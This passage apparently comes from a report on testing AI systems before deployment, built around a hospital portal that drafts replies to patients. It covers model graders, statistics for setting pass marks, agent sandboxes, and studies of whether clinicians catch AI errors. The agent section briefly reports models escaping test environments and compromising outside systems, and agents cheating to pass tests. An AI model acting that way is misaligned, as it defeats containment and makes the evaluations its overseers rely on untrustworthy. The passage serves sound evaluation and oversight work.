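Two other NIST projects are closer to what a deployer needs. In a pilot called ARIA, NIST combined fixed prompts and red-teaming with field tests. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. It is still a draft, and comments closed on October 6, 2026. Practitioners evidently want more help with field work, since a NIST report on monitoring (2026) found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies.

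### Using a model as the grader

Suppose the hospital has 600 test cases, runs each five times and asks four questions about each reply. Clinicians would have to give 12,000 marks, which would take 100 hours at 30 seconds each, and they would have to start again after every change to the system prompt. Many testers therefore use another language model as an automated grader.

The grader model receives the patient's message, the reply, the reference answer and one question, and returns yes or no. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a grader of this kind, at its least random setting. They first removed the tested model's internal reasoning so that the grader marked only the visible answer, and they gave the grader rules for treating differently written numbers and units as equal. When NIST used models to review records of tests, the models did best with concrete examples of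 both the behaviour NIST was looking for and behaviour it was not. The hospital could give its grader a reply that mentions the chest pain but offers no urgent advice, labelled as a failure.

Before the hospital relies on the grader, clinicians should mark a sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the testers should compare the two sets of judgements. Here is an invented result for 200 replies.

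| | Clinicians: faulty | Clinicians: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: faulty** | 14 | 9 |
| **Grader: acceptable** | 6 | 171 |

The grader agreed with the clinicians on 185 of the 200 replies, or 92.5%, but a grader that accepted every reply would have agreed on 90%. This grader accepted 6 of the 20 faulty replies (30%) and rejected 9 of the 180 acceptable ones (5%).

The overall error rate can hide these mistakes. The grader flags 11.5% of replies as faulty, close to the clinicians' 10%, but only because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If the developers improved the system until 2% of replies were faulty, the same grader would flag about 6%. Testers can correct for this once they have measured both kinds of mistake.

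Kelly and colleagues checked their grader by having a model from another company re-examine the answers it had marked wrong. The second model judged that about 3% of them might be right or defensible. This suggests that the grader rejected few correct answers, but the check did not cover the answers it accepted. Their questions have short, objective answers, so a grader is less likely to accept a wrong one than it would be with a letter to a patient. For the hospital, accepting a wrong dose is the worse mistake, so its clinicians should also read a sample of the replies that passed.

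RAND calls expert marking slow and expensive, but reports that existing model graders suffer from bias and low robustness. Their marks can also differ from experts' judgements, especially in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a grader may give higher marks to models from its own provider. A second grader from another company is a useful check, but two models that agree may both be wrong. The hospital should therefore repeat the comparison with clinicians whenever it changes the grader model or the criteria.

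### Repeated runs and close variants

A single run can easily miss an intermittent fault. If the system omits the warning about chest pain in 20% of runs, there is an 80% chance that a single run will include the warning, a 33% chance that five runs all will, and an 11% chance that ten all will.

*Humanity's First Exam* accounts for such faults in its scoring. It puts each question to a model six times and calculates the chance that four runs, picked at random from the six, are all correct. If five of the six are correct, the model scores 83% for a single try but only 33% for consistency, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the wrong answer. The score for a group of four related questions is their four consistency scores multiplied together.

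This calculation lowers the five best models' average to 86%. Results for three of the 18 models show how a small difference on one try can become a large one.

| Model | One try at one question | Four tries at one question, all correct | Four tries at each of four related questions, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
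| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of Claude Opus 5.5's shortfall. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

Repeated runs expose intermittent failures, but testers also need variants of each task, because a model may always fail one version and always pass the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question groups with any failure had just one troublesome question. A tester who had tried only one of the other three questions would have recorded a pass. For the portal, the testers might move the mention of chest pain from the last line to the middle of the message, or have the patient write "tight chest" instead.

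Changing provider may not help with such a fault. Kelly and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to fail the same questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

The single-try error rate is still the right figure for estimating how many patients will receive a bad draft, and therefore the hospital's residual risk, because a patient sends one message and gets one reply. The strict score is more useful for deciding how far to trust a pass on a particular case, and for evaluating agents, which have to get many steps right in a row. Researchers at Princeton University similarly called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" in their comments on NIST's January draft, and urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective.

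Testers must also use the settings the hospital will use after release. When Kelly and colleagues switched Claude Sonnet 5.5 from its highest reasoning setting to a low one, the model's score for whole groups fell from 67.6% to 35.3%. A hospital that tested at the high setting and then chose the low one to save money would have to test again.

### Testing systems that act

If the hospital later wants the system to book appointments and send prescription renewals to the pharmacy, a test could cancel a real patient's appointment. The testers therefore need an isolated copy of the booking and pharmacy systems, filled with invented records. The copy should have its own passwords, a mail server that delivers nothing, and no network connection to the live systems or the internet. Telling the model that it is only a test would not prevent it from changing real records if it had access to them.

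Even leading AI companies have failed to contain models during tests. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their environment during a test of hacking ability and compromised another company's systems. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real outside systems. A booking assistant is much less likely to break out than a model asked to hack, but a hospital could do similar damage by leaving a working email password in the test copy.

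Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that organisations should validate the test environment too, including its network routes and passwords. They also advise rating an agent's risk by what it could plausibly reach if a control failed, not only by what its normal workflow allows. Testers should therefore try to reach the live systems from inside the test environment before they start the agent.

Testers have to check an agent's steps as well as its result. An agent might book the right appointment after opening three other patients' records, and a tester who checked only the calendar would find nothing wrong. Agents can also pass a test by cheating, which NIST describes as a growing problem for evaluators. NIST had too many records of agents' steps for people to read them all, so it used models to score each record against a list of known ways to cheat. It expects evaluators to keep combining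 such tools with manual inspection.

The invented records should be as untidy as the real ones, with duplicate entries, missing results and conflicting instructions from two clinics. Testers should also simulate failures, such as the pharmacy system stopping halfway through a renewal, which might cause the agent to send the same prescription twice. Staff should practise stopping the agent in the middle of a task, because a stop button that works at the start may come too late once the agent has taken many steps.

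### Testing the reviewers

If the hospital relies on clinicians to catch the system's errors, it needs to test whether they do. Burugupalli and colleagues make this argument in *VITAL*. They rate the risk before counting any safeguards, as the hospital does when it sets a tier, and then treat human review as a control that the organisation must validate as part of the workflow. They consider oversight effective only if reviewers have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. For example, a clinician who sees the reply but not the documents behind it can't tell that the search missed the kidney test. An approval given too early may offer little control over what an agent does next.

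The argument is persuasive, but how many faults the framework finds has not yet been measured. It has been applied to two existing systems at AstraZeneca and two illustrative ones, and a study of 12 to 18 months is planned. Limited evaluation is common in the field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to put responsible-AI principles into practice and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer evaluated them in realistic settings.

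A trial with planted errors is a practical way to test the clinicians. The testers take drafts that experts have already found sound, add a known error to some, and mix these into what looks like an ordinary day's queue. The clinicians review the queue on their usual screen with their usual time limits. The testers then calculate the catch rate, which is the share of planted errors that the clinicians stop. They should also count the sound drafts that clinicians reject, because a clinician who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

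The planted errors should resemble the system's own failures in earlier tests, since a reviewer might spot a clumsy invented mistake but miss a fluent one from the model. The testers should also report each kind of error separately. If reviewers catch 19 of 20 wrong doses but only 8 of 20 omitted emergency warnings, the overall catch rate of about 68% would hide the fact that they missed most of the omitted warnings.

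If half the drafts in the trial contain a planted error, reviewers will soon become more alert than usual. At a more realistic rate of 5%, a trial with 40 planted errors would need 800 drafts. At two minutes per draft, that is about 27 hours of clinicians' time, or less than three hours each for ten clinicians. A hospital that can't spare that time could plant errors more densely, but should then treat the catch rate as optimistic.

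Clinicians should know that the hospital runs such trials, but not which drafts are part of one. Managers should not use the results to discipline individuals, or clinicians may put more effort into spotting the trial than into reading the drafts. The portal must hold back every altered draft, even if a clinician approves it, so that no planted error reaches a patient. The hospital can then replace the assessors' guess that clinicians would catch 50% to 90% of missed emergencies with the rate from the trial. In the example above, that rate is 40%, which is below the assessors' range.

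## How many test cases are needed and how to set a pass mark

The clinicians' 40% catch rate for omitted emergency warnings came from only 20 drafts, so the true rate could easily be 25% or 60%. Scores for the drafts themselves are uncertain for the same reason. The hospital has to work out how far each score could be from the true rate before it decides whether the system passes.

### From a score to a range

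Suppose the testers mark 300 randomly chosen drafts and find a consequential error in 15. Their best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but another 300 messages from the same archive might have produced 10 failures or 20. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, would produce a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

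(f + z²/2n ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here f is the share of cases that failed, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 15 failures in 300 cases, the interval runs from 3.1% to 8.1%. For a portal that drafts 10,000 replies, that is 310 to 810 faulty drafts a month.

Many testers use a simpler textbook formula, f ± z × √(f(1 − f)/n), which works well for thousands of cases but not for small test sets. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 cases, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If no case fails, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the system never fails. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or a Bayesian equivalent.

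Halving the width of the confidence interval for the error rate takes about four times as many cases. If the testers marked 1,200 drafts and found 60 errors, the interval would still run from 3.9% to 6.4%.

### When no case fails

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one case passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can rule out any p that would make a clean result very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

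(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the boundary is roughly p = 3/n.

| Cases, all of which pass | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults, but a clean result on 50 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of one reply in 17. IMDA also estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. This is too low, because a test of that size has only a 63% chance of including a failure that rare, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

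Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the value of a clean result depends on how common the fault is, and so disagrees with some critics who conclude from such numbers that safety tests are close to worthless. A test of 520 prompts gives good evidence about a fault that would appear in 1% of replies. It is nearly useless for telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, since a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate.

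### Rare and severe errors

The hospital's assessors guessed that between 0.2 and 10 drafts in every 10,000 would miss an emergency. To show by random sampling that the rate is below one in 10,000, the testers would need 29,956 drafts without a miss. That is three months of messages and, at 30 seconds each, 250 hours of marking. A random sample of a few hundred drafts can't rule out an error this rare, even if none of them misses an emergency.

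Testing on the separate set of emergency messages gives stronger assurance than the random sample, with a hundredth as many cases. If the drafts miss none of 299 emergencies, the testers can conclude that the system misses less than 1% of emergencies. With at most 50 emergencies a month, the drafts would miss no more than one every two months on average, before counting any that a clinician catches when reading them.

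This conclusion depends on the estimate of 50 emergencies a month and on how well the test emergencies represent real ones. Staff found many of the test emergencies by looking for urgent phone calls and incident reports, so the set will contain few emergencies that nobody recognised at the time, which are probably the hardest.

Red-teaming can provide strong evidence from few attempts, but only if it distinguishes acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack succeeds against 90% of unacceptable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful attack is nine times as likely with an acceptable system, so it makes it much more likely that the system is acceptable. It provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no failures, when those prompts are used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. An attack that succeeds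 against 90% of both kinds of system provides no evidence. A hospital will seldom know these percentages for its own red team, so it usually can't calculate how much evidence a clean result provides.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to trigger a fault, then uses how quickly that likelihood rises among the riskiest queries in a set of 1,000 to predict how high it might get among 100,000. According to the paper, the forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries. The forecasts could help a hospital decide where to test more, but they are a weak basis for approving a system whose errors could kill someone.

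### Correcting for a grader that makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that every mark is right. If a language model does the marking, the testers need to know its sensitivity and specificity, measured against clinicians' marks. Sensitivity is the share of faulty replies that the grader marks as faulty, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it marks as acceptable. Suppose the testers improve the grader's instructions and try it on a fresh sample of 200 replies. It flags 16 of the 20 faulty replies and accepts 171 of the 180 others, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95.

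The grader then marks 400 new replies and flags 35 of them, or 8.75%. To correct for the grader's two kinds of mistake, the testers calculate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%. To check this, suppose 20 of the 400 replies are faulty. The grader should flag 80% of those (16) and 5% of the other 380 (19), for a total of 35.

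The formula comes from a 1978 paper on imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the grader's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the test itself. The paper counts correct answers as positives, so its sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa. The table below shows how the interval widens in the hospital's example, where the estimate is 5% in every row.

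| How the testers mark the 400 replies | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| Clinicians mark them all | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| Model grader, with sensitivity and specificity known exactly | 1.8% to 9.2% |
| Model grader, with both estimated from the 200 replies | 0% to 11.2% |

Having the grader mark more replies would barely help. With 4,000 replies and the same share flagged, the last interval would still run from 0% to 9.4%, because the testers would know no more about the grader. They need more marks from clinicians, particularly on acceptable replies. Most replies are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated specificity causes a large error in the estimated number of false alarms. The same 35 flags would imply an error rate of 7.5% if the true specificity were 0.97, but 2.4% if it were 0.93.

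The correction also fails for a poor grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a grader better than random guessing. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this makes the result unstable and can widen the interval sharply. The hospital would do better to replace such a grader than to correct its marks.

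### Why five runs are not five cases

If the system misreads a message once, it will probably misread it again, so a second reply to that message adds less information than a reply to a new one. Running each of 300 messages five times produces 1,500 replies, but using 1,500 as n in the formulas would overstate how much information those replies provide.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this with 16 models and 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Intervals that treated every run as a separate case were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The effective number of cases is

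total runs / (1 + (runs per case − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between runs of the same case. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The median in the study was 0.74. At that value, the hospital's 1,500 replies are worth about 377 separate messages. If 75 of the replies failed, the interval would run from 3.2% to 7.7%, not from 4.0% to 6.2%. The hospital's own correlation may differ, since the study covered only code and one randomness setting, but Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per case are enough to estimate it.

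Counting repeated runs as separate test cases is most dangerous when nothing fails. If testers run 60 emergencies five times each and the system always treats the same message in the same way, they have only 60 cases. With no failures, those cases show a miss rate below 4.9%, whereas 300 independent cases would show one below 1%. Close variants of one message, or several messages from one patient, are not fully independent cases either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error, the basic measure of a score's uncertainty.

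NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its 2026 guidance on test statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs give a much more precise estimate of accuracy on the fixed set, but the hospital needs to know accuracy on the wider population because next month's patients will write new messages.

Repeated runs remain useful for finding intermittent faults, but even 150 runs can miss one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 prompts on two models, first five times each and then another 150 times each. Seven prompts for one model and eight for the other produced a failure in the first five runs but none in the next 150.

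### Unrepresentative and overused test cases

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which messages were sampled, but not for a test set whose mix of messages differs from live use. Suppose drafts are faulty for 4% of messages from patients who write fluent English and 12% of messages from those who don't. If the second group wrote 10% of the test messages, the test would show an error rate of 4.8%. If they write 30% of the live messages, the true rate is 6.4%, and a larger test with the same mix would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure. Testers who know the live mix can reweight the results to match it, but they can't correct for kinds of message missing from the test set, such as the questions patients start asking once they notice that replies arrive within minutes.

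Tuning a system on its own test set can improve the score by luck alone. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the system prompt on the same 300 messages, and every version has a true error rate of 5%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the luckiest version will typically fail on only eight or nine messages, or about 3%. The developers will choose that version and report its score, although it is no better than the other 19.

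*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It recommends three sets with no overlap: two to five cases for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. For the hospital, this split could leave too few cases for the final test. Only 60 to 90 of 300 emergencies would remain, and even no misses in 90 cases can't show a miss rate below 3.3%. A deployer with a severe hazard should first work out how many cases the final test needs and then tune on the rest.

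Once developers have studied and fixed the failures in the final set, those messages belong with the tuning cases, and the next score must come from new messages.

### Setting the limits before the test

IMDA advises organisations to set pass marks before testing, so that nobody changes them after seeing the results. It also warns that a system can pass with 99% accuracy even if the 1% of failures are critical. For severe or illegal output, it recommends a "hard gate" of zero failures. A hard gate also needs to specify the number of test cases, because zero failures in 30 cases is much weaker evidence than zero in 3,000.

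The hospital should therefore set a limit for each hazard based on its severity, and compare that limit with the upper end of the interval, not the raw score. The example results below are invented, and use the zero-failure limit where nothing failed and the Wilson interval elsewhere.

| Fault | Severity | Limit set in advance | Failures | Upper end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | 4 | 1% of emergency messages | 0 of 300 | 0.99% | Pass |
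| Wrong medication instruction | 4 | 1% of replies about medicines | 3 of 600 | 1.5% | Fail |
| Privacy leak | 3 | 1% of attempts to obtain another patient's details | 0 of 200 | 1.5% | Fail: too few attempts |
| Clumsy tone | 1 | 20% of ordinary drafts | 45 of 300 | 19.5% | Pass |

The system gave wrong medication instructions in 0.5% of replies, half the limit, but the test doesn't show that the true rate is below 1%. If the hospital had combined all four rows, the overall pass rate would have been 96.6%. That would have cleared the default pass mark of 95% in Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies. However, Litmus also requires an investigation of any failure in a high-stakes category.

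The testers should also choose the type of interval in advance. The zero-failure limit allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits that 5% between two sides. With 0 failures in 300 cases, the upper end of the Wilson interval is 1.3%, so the choice of interval decides whether the system passes on missed emergencies.

A strict mark can reject a good system too. If drafts really miss 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, they have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a miss. A larger test can allow for a miss, since one miss in 473 cases is also enough to show a rate below 1%. The testers have to choose the number of cases beforehand, because a team that keeps adding cases until the result looks good may eventually pass a bad system.

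The hospital should base the limit on how much harm it is prepared to accept, compared with what happens now. Before testing the system, it could have staff answer the same 300 emergency messages without it. Suppose they miss six, or 2%, with an interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. The interval for the share of the system's misses that clinicians catch starts at 22%, so they might fail to catch as many as 78%. If drafts miss no more than 1% of emergencies, at most 0.78% of emergencies would go uncorrected, which is below 0.9%, the lowest estimate for staff working alone.

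This limit is cautious because it combines several pessimistic assumptions. At 50 emergencies a month, it would still allow almost five uncorrected misses a year, compared with 12 at the staff's miss rate of 2%. A medical director might want fewer, but a much stricter limit could also harm patients by keeping out a system that would miss fewer emergencies than the staff do.

IMDA allows organisations to adjust a pass mark after testing if they have evidence for the change and document it, for instance when they have added a safeguard later in the process. The hospital could relax the limit for drafts if a new trial showed that clinicians caught 90% of omitted warnings. It shouldn't relax the limit just because the system nearly met it, and the people who sign off the risk tier should be the ones to grant any waiver.

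## How well people catch errors in AI output

In the hospital's invented trial, clinicians caught only 40% of the drafts that left out an emergency warning. In similar experiments with real doctors, catch rates range from 25% to 83%. The doctors at the top of that range had an easier error to find and already knew the patient's case.

### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly what the hospital plans to do. Their experiment appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises it. Twenty primary care physicians from one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the replies and "sent" them in a simulation.

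Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typing error in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

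At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the one about the child. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits. On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The catch rate was therefore no higher than 35% for any of the four errors, whereas the hospital's assessors had guessed at least 50%. The experiment was small, though. Five catches out of 20 give a 95% interval of 11% to 47%, and four errors can't represent every kind of mistake a system makes. The physicians may have been less careful because no real patient was waiting for a reply. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, compared with 5% in the hospital example, which should have made the physicians more alert.

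All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. That comparison matters more for deciding whether to use AI at all than for deciding how far to rely on a clinician's approval, since the physicians usually failed to stop these four drafts.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

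Three assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The gap of 11.6 points in the average score probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only half the cases in the second group contained errors. If those physicians did as well as the others on the cases without errors, they scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors. Also, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT's advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

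In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that it shows the effect of wrong information in general more than automation bias. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT and neither had a human adviser for comparison. An error in a referral letter might have misled the physicians just as much. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same wrong advice and telling one of them that it came from a senior colleague. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

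The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. A hospital can warn clinicians about AI if they trust machines too much, but the warning will do little if wrong information misleads them whatever its source. In that case, they need to form their own view from the patient's message before they read the draft.

A larger experiment seems at first to contradict these results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, with AI suggestions that were wrong for two or three of the photographs. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, accordingly reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors.

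The physicians' results are weak evidence that expertise protects against wrong AI advice. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have looked unaffected. Better evidence that expertise helps comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

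### Evidence in favour of review

The highest catch rate comes from a study in a Seoul emergency department. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. One of the 50 drafts contained a confabulation, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

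Five out of six is 83%, but the 95% interval runs from 44% to 97%, and the figure is based on a single error. The physicians had written their own note about the same patient earlier that day, so they had good reason to know there was no splint. A clinician who opens a portal message for the first time doesn't have that advantage.

Three other emergency physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, then rated the edited notes as more complete and more correct than the handwritten ones. However, they rated the unedited drafts slightly higher still, at 4.45 out of 5 for correctness against 4.38 after editing. That difference was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only the first time each rater saw a draft. Review therefore removed a false record of treatment in most cases without raising the average rating for correctness. A hospital that looked only at average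 quality could wrongly conclude that review was useless.

Clinicians can catch errors reasonably well when the output is short and its source is in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of machine-read electrocardiograms. When the machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, which implies they rejected the rest. The errors they accepted still did harm, because some patients received heart drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

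Records of everyday use also show that clinicians don't approve everything. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. But a clinician may reject a draft without having found an error, for example because they dislike its tone or find it quicker to type two lines.

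*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot for patients referred to specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying of its output. This comparison does not show how often doctors catch the chatbot's errors, because it did not involve known errors that they should have corrected.

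### Law, public services and software

In law, most of the evidence is of errors that nobody caught before filing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. People without a lawyer filed some of these, but attorneys filed others, and several of the attorneys told the court that they had not had time to check. An invented case should be among the easier errors to find, because looking up the citation is enough. The count cannot give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many invented cases lawyers found and deleted before filing.

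Some of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) worried more about misleading summaries than plainly wrong citations, because the summaries were harder to detect. One gave the example of asking an AI tool whether Missouri courts recognise temporary insanity as a defence. The tool may cite a real case but describe it wrongly, and a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

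*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) covers about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and concludes that 76% needed no human intervention. That share includes wrong results if an evaluator could recognise the mistake at once, such as a misplaced digit. Counting these results this way assumes that evaluators will look at them and notice the mistakes, but at least 13 of the 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed a typing error in the name of a medicine.

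Software developers can run automated tests on AI-written code before a person reads it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* cites a 2025 study by Rein, who found that code which passed such tests was often still unfit for use. Someone therefore still has to read the code, but the finding doesn't show how many faults that person would catch. None of these non-medical studies measured the share of errors that reviewers caught. A law firm or public agency can copy the method of the medical experiments, but it would have to plant errors in its own documents to get a usable figure.

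### Why people miss errors

One likely cause is the trust people build up while a system is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
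|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, and experience reduced but did not eliminate it. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the deference came from seeing those first. The product also did not generate text, so the figures may not apply to AI-drafted letters.

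Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the gap that opens when people rely on a system more than its reliability justifies. They argue that each satisfactory use increases reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to reduce it again. Their perspective article does not measure this effect, but the hospital example shows how rarely a reviewer may see such a failure. If drafts miss 1% of 50 emergencies a month and ten clinicians share the work equally, each clinician will see a draft that misses an emergency about once in 20 months, after approving some 20,000 drafts. Few people could stay alert for that long. A better model would make these errors even rarer, so clinicians may catch a smaller share of them.

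Managers may not notice the decline. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, that an institution observes only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose 500 of the portal's 10,000 drafts are faulty. If clinicians catch 80% of these, they record 400 corrections and send out 100 faulty replies. If they catch only 40%, they record 200 corrections and send out 300. A manager who watched only the number of corrections would think the system was making half as many errors.

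Fluent writing is another suspected cause, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but notes that none of the studies it reviews tested it directly. Xu and colleagues came closer in a separate experiment, in which 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous. A wrong AI prediction lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points when a language model added a prose explanation. The physicians showed no such pattern. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence. If so, fluency is most dangerous when reviewers work outside their own field, such as when a receptionist approves replies about medicines.

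Time pressure makes review worse even when no AI is involved. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment had no such time quota, but the researchers suggested that overworked doctors may eagerly adopt any technology that seems likely to ease their workload, despite the risks.

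Omissions pose a different problem, because to notice that a warning is missing, the clinician has to work out from the patient's message what a good reply should contain. Biro and colleagues' results only weakly support the view that omissions are harder to catch, because 15 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, including the typing error. In the Seoul study, six drafts left something out, but 58% of the physicians' handwritten notes for those cases left out the same item. Song and colleagues took this as a sign that the missing details were minor. It may also mean that doctors tend to overlook the same things the model leaves out, which would make them poorly placed to correct it.

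### What helps reviewers catch more

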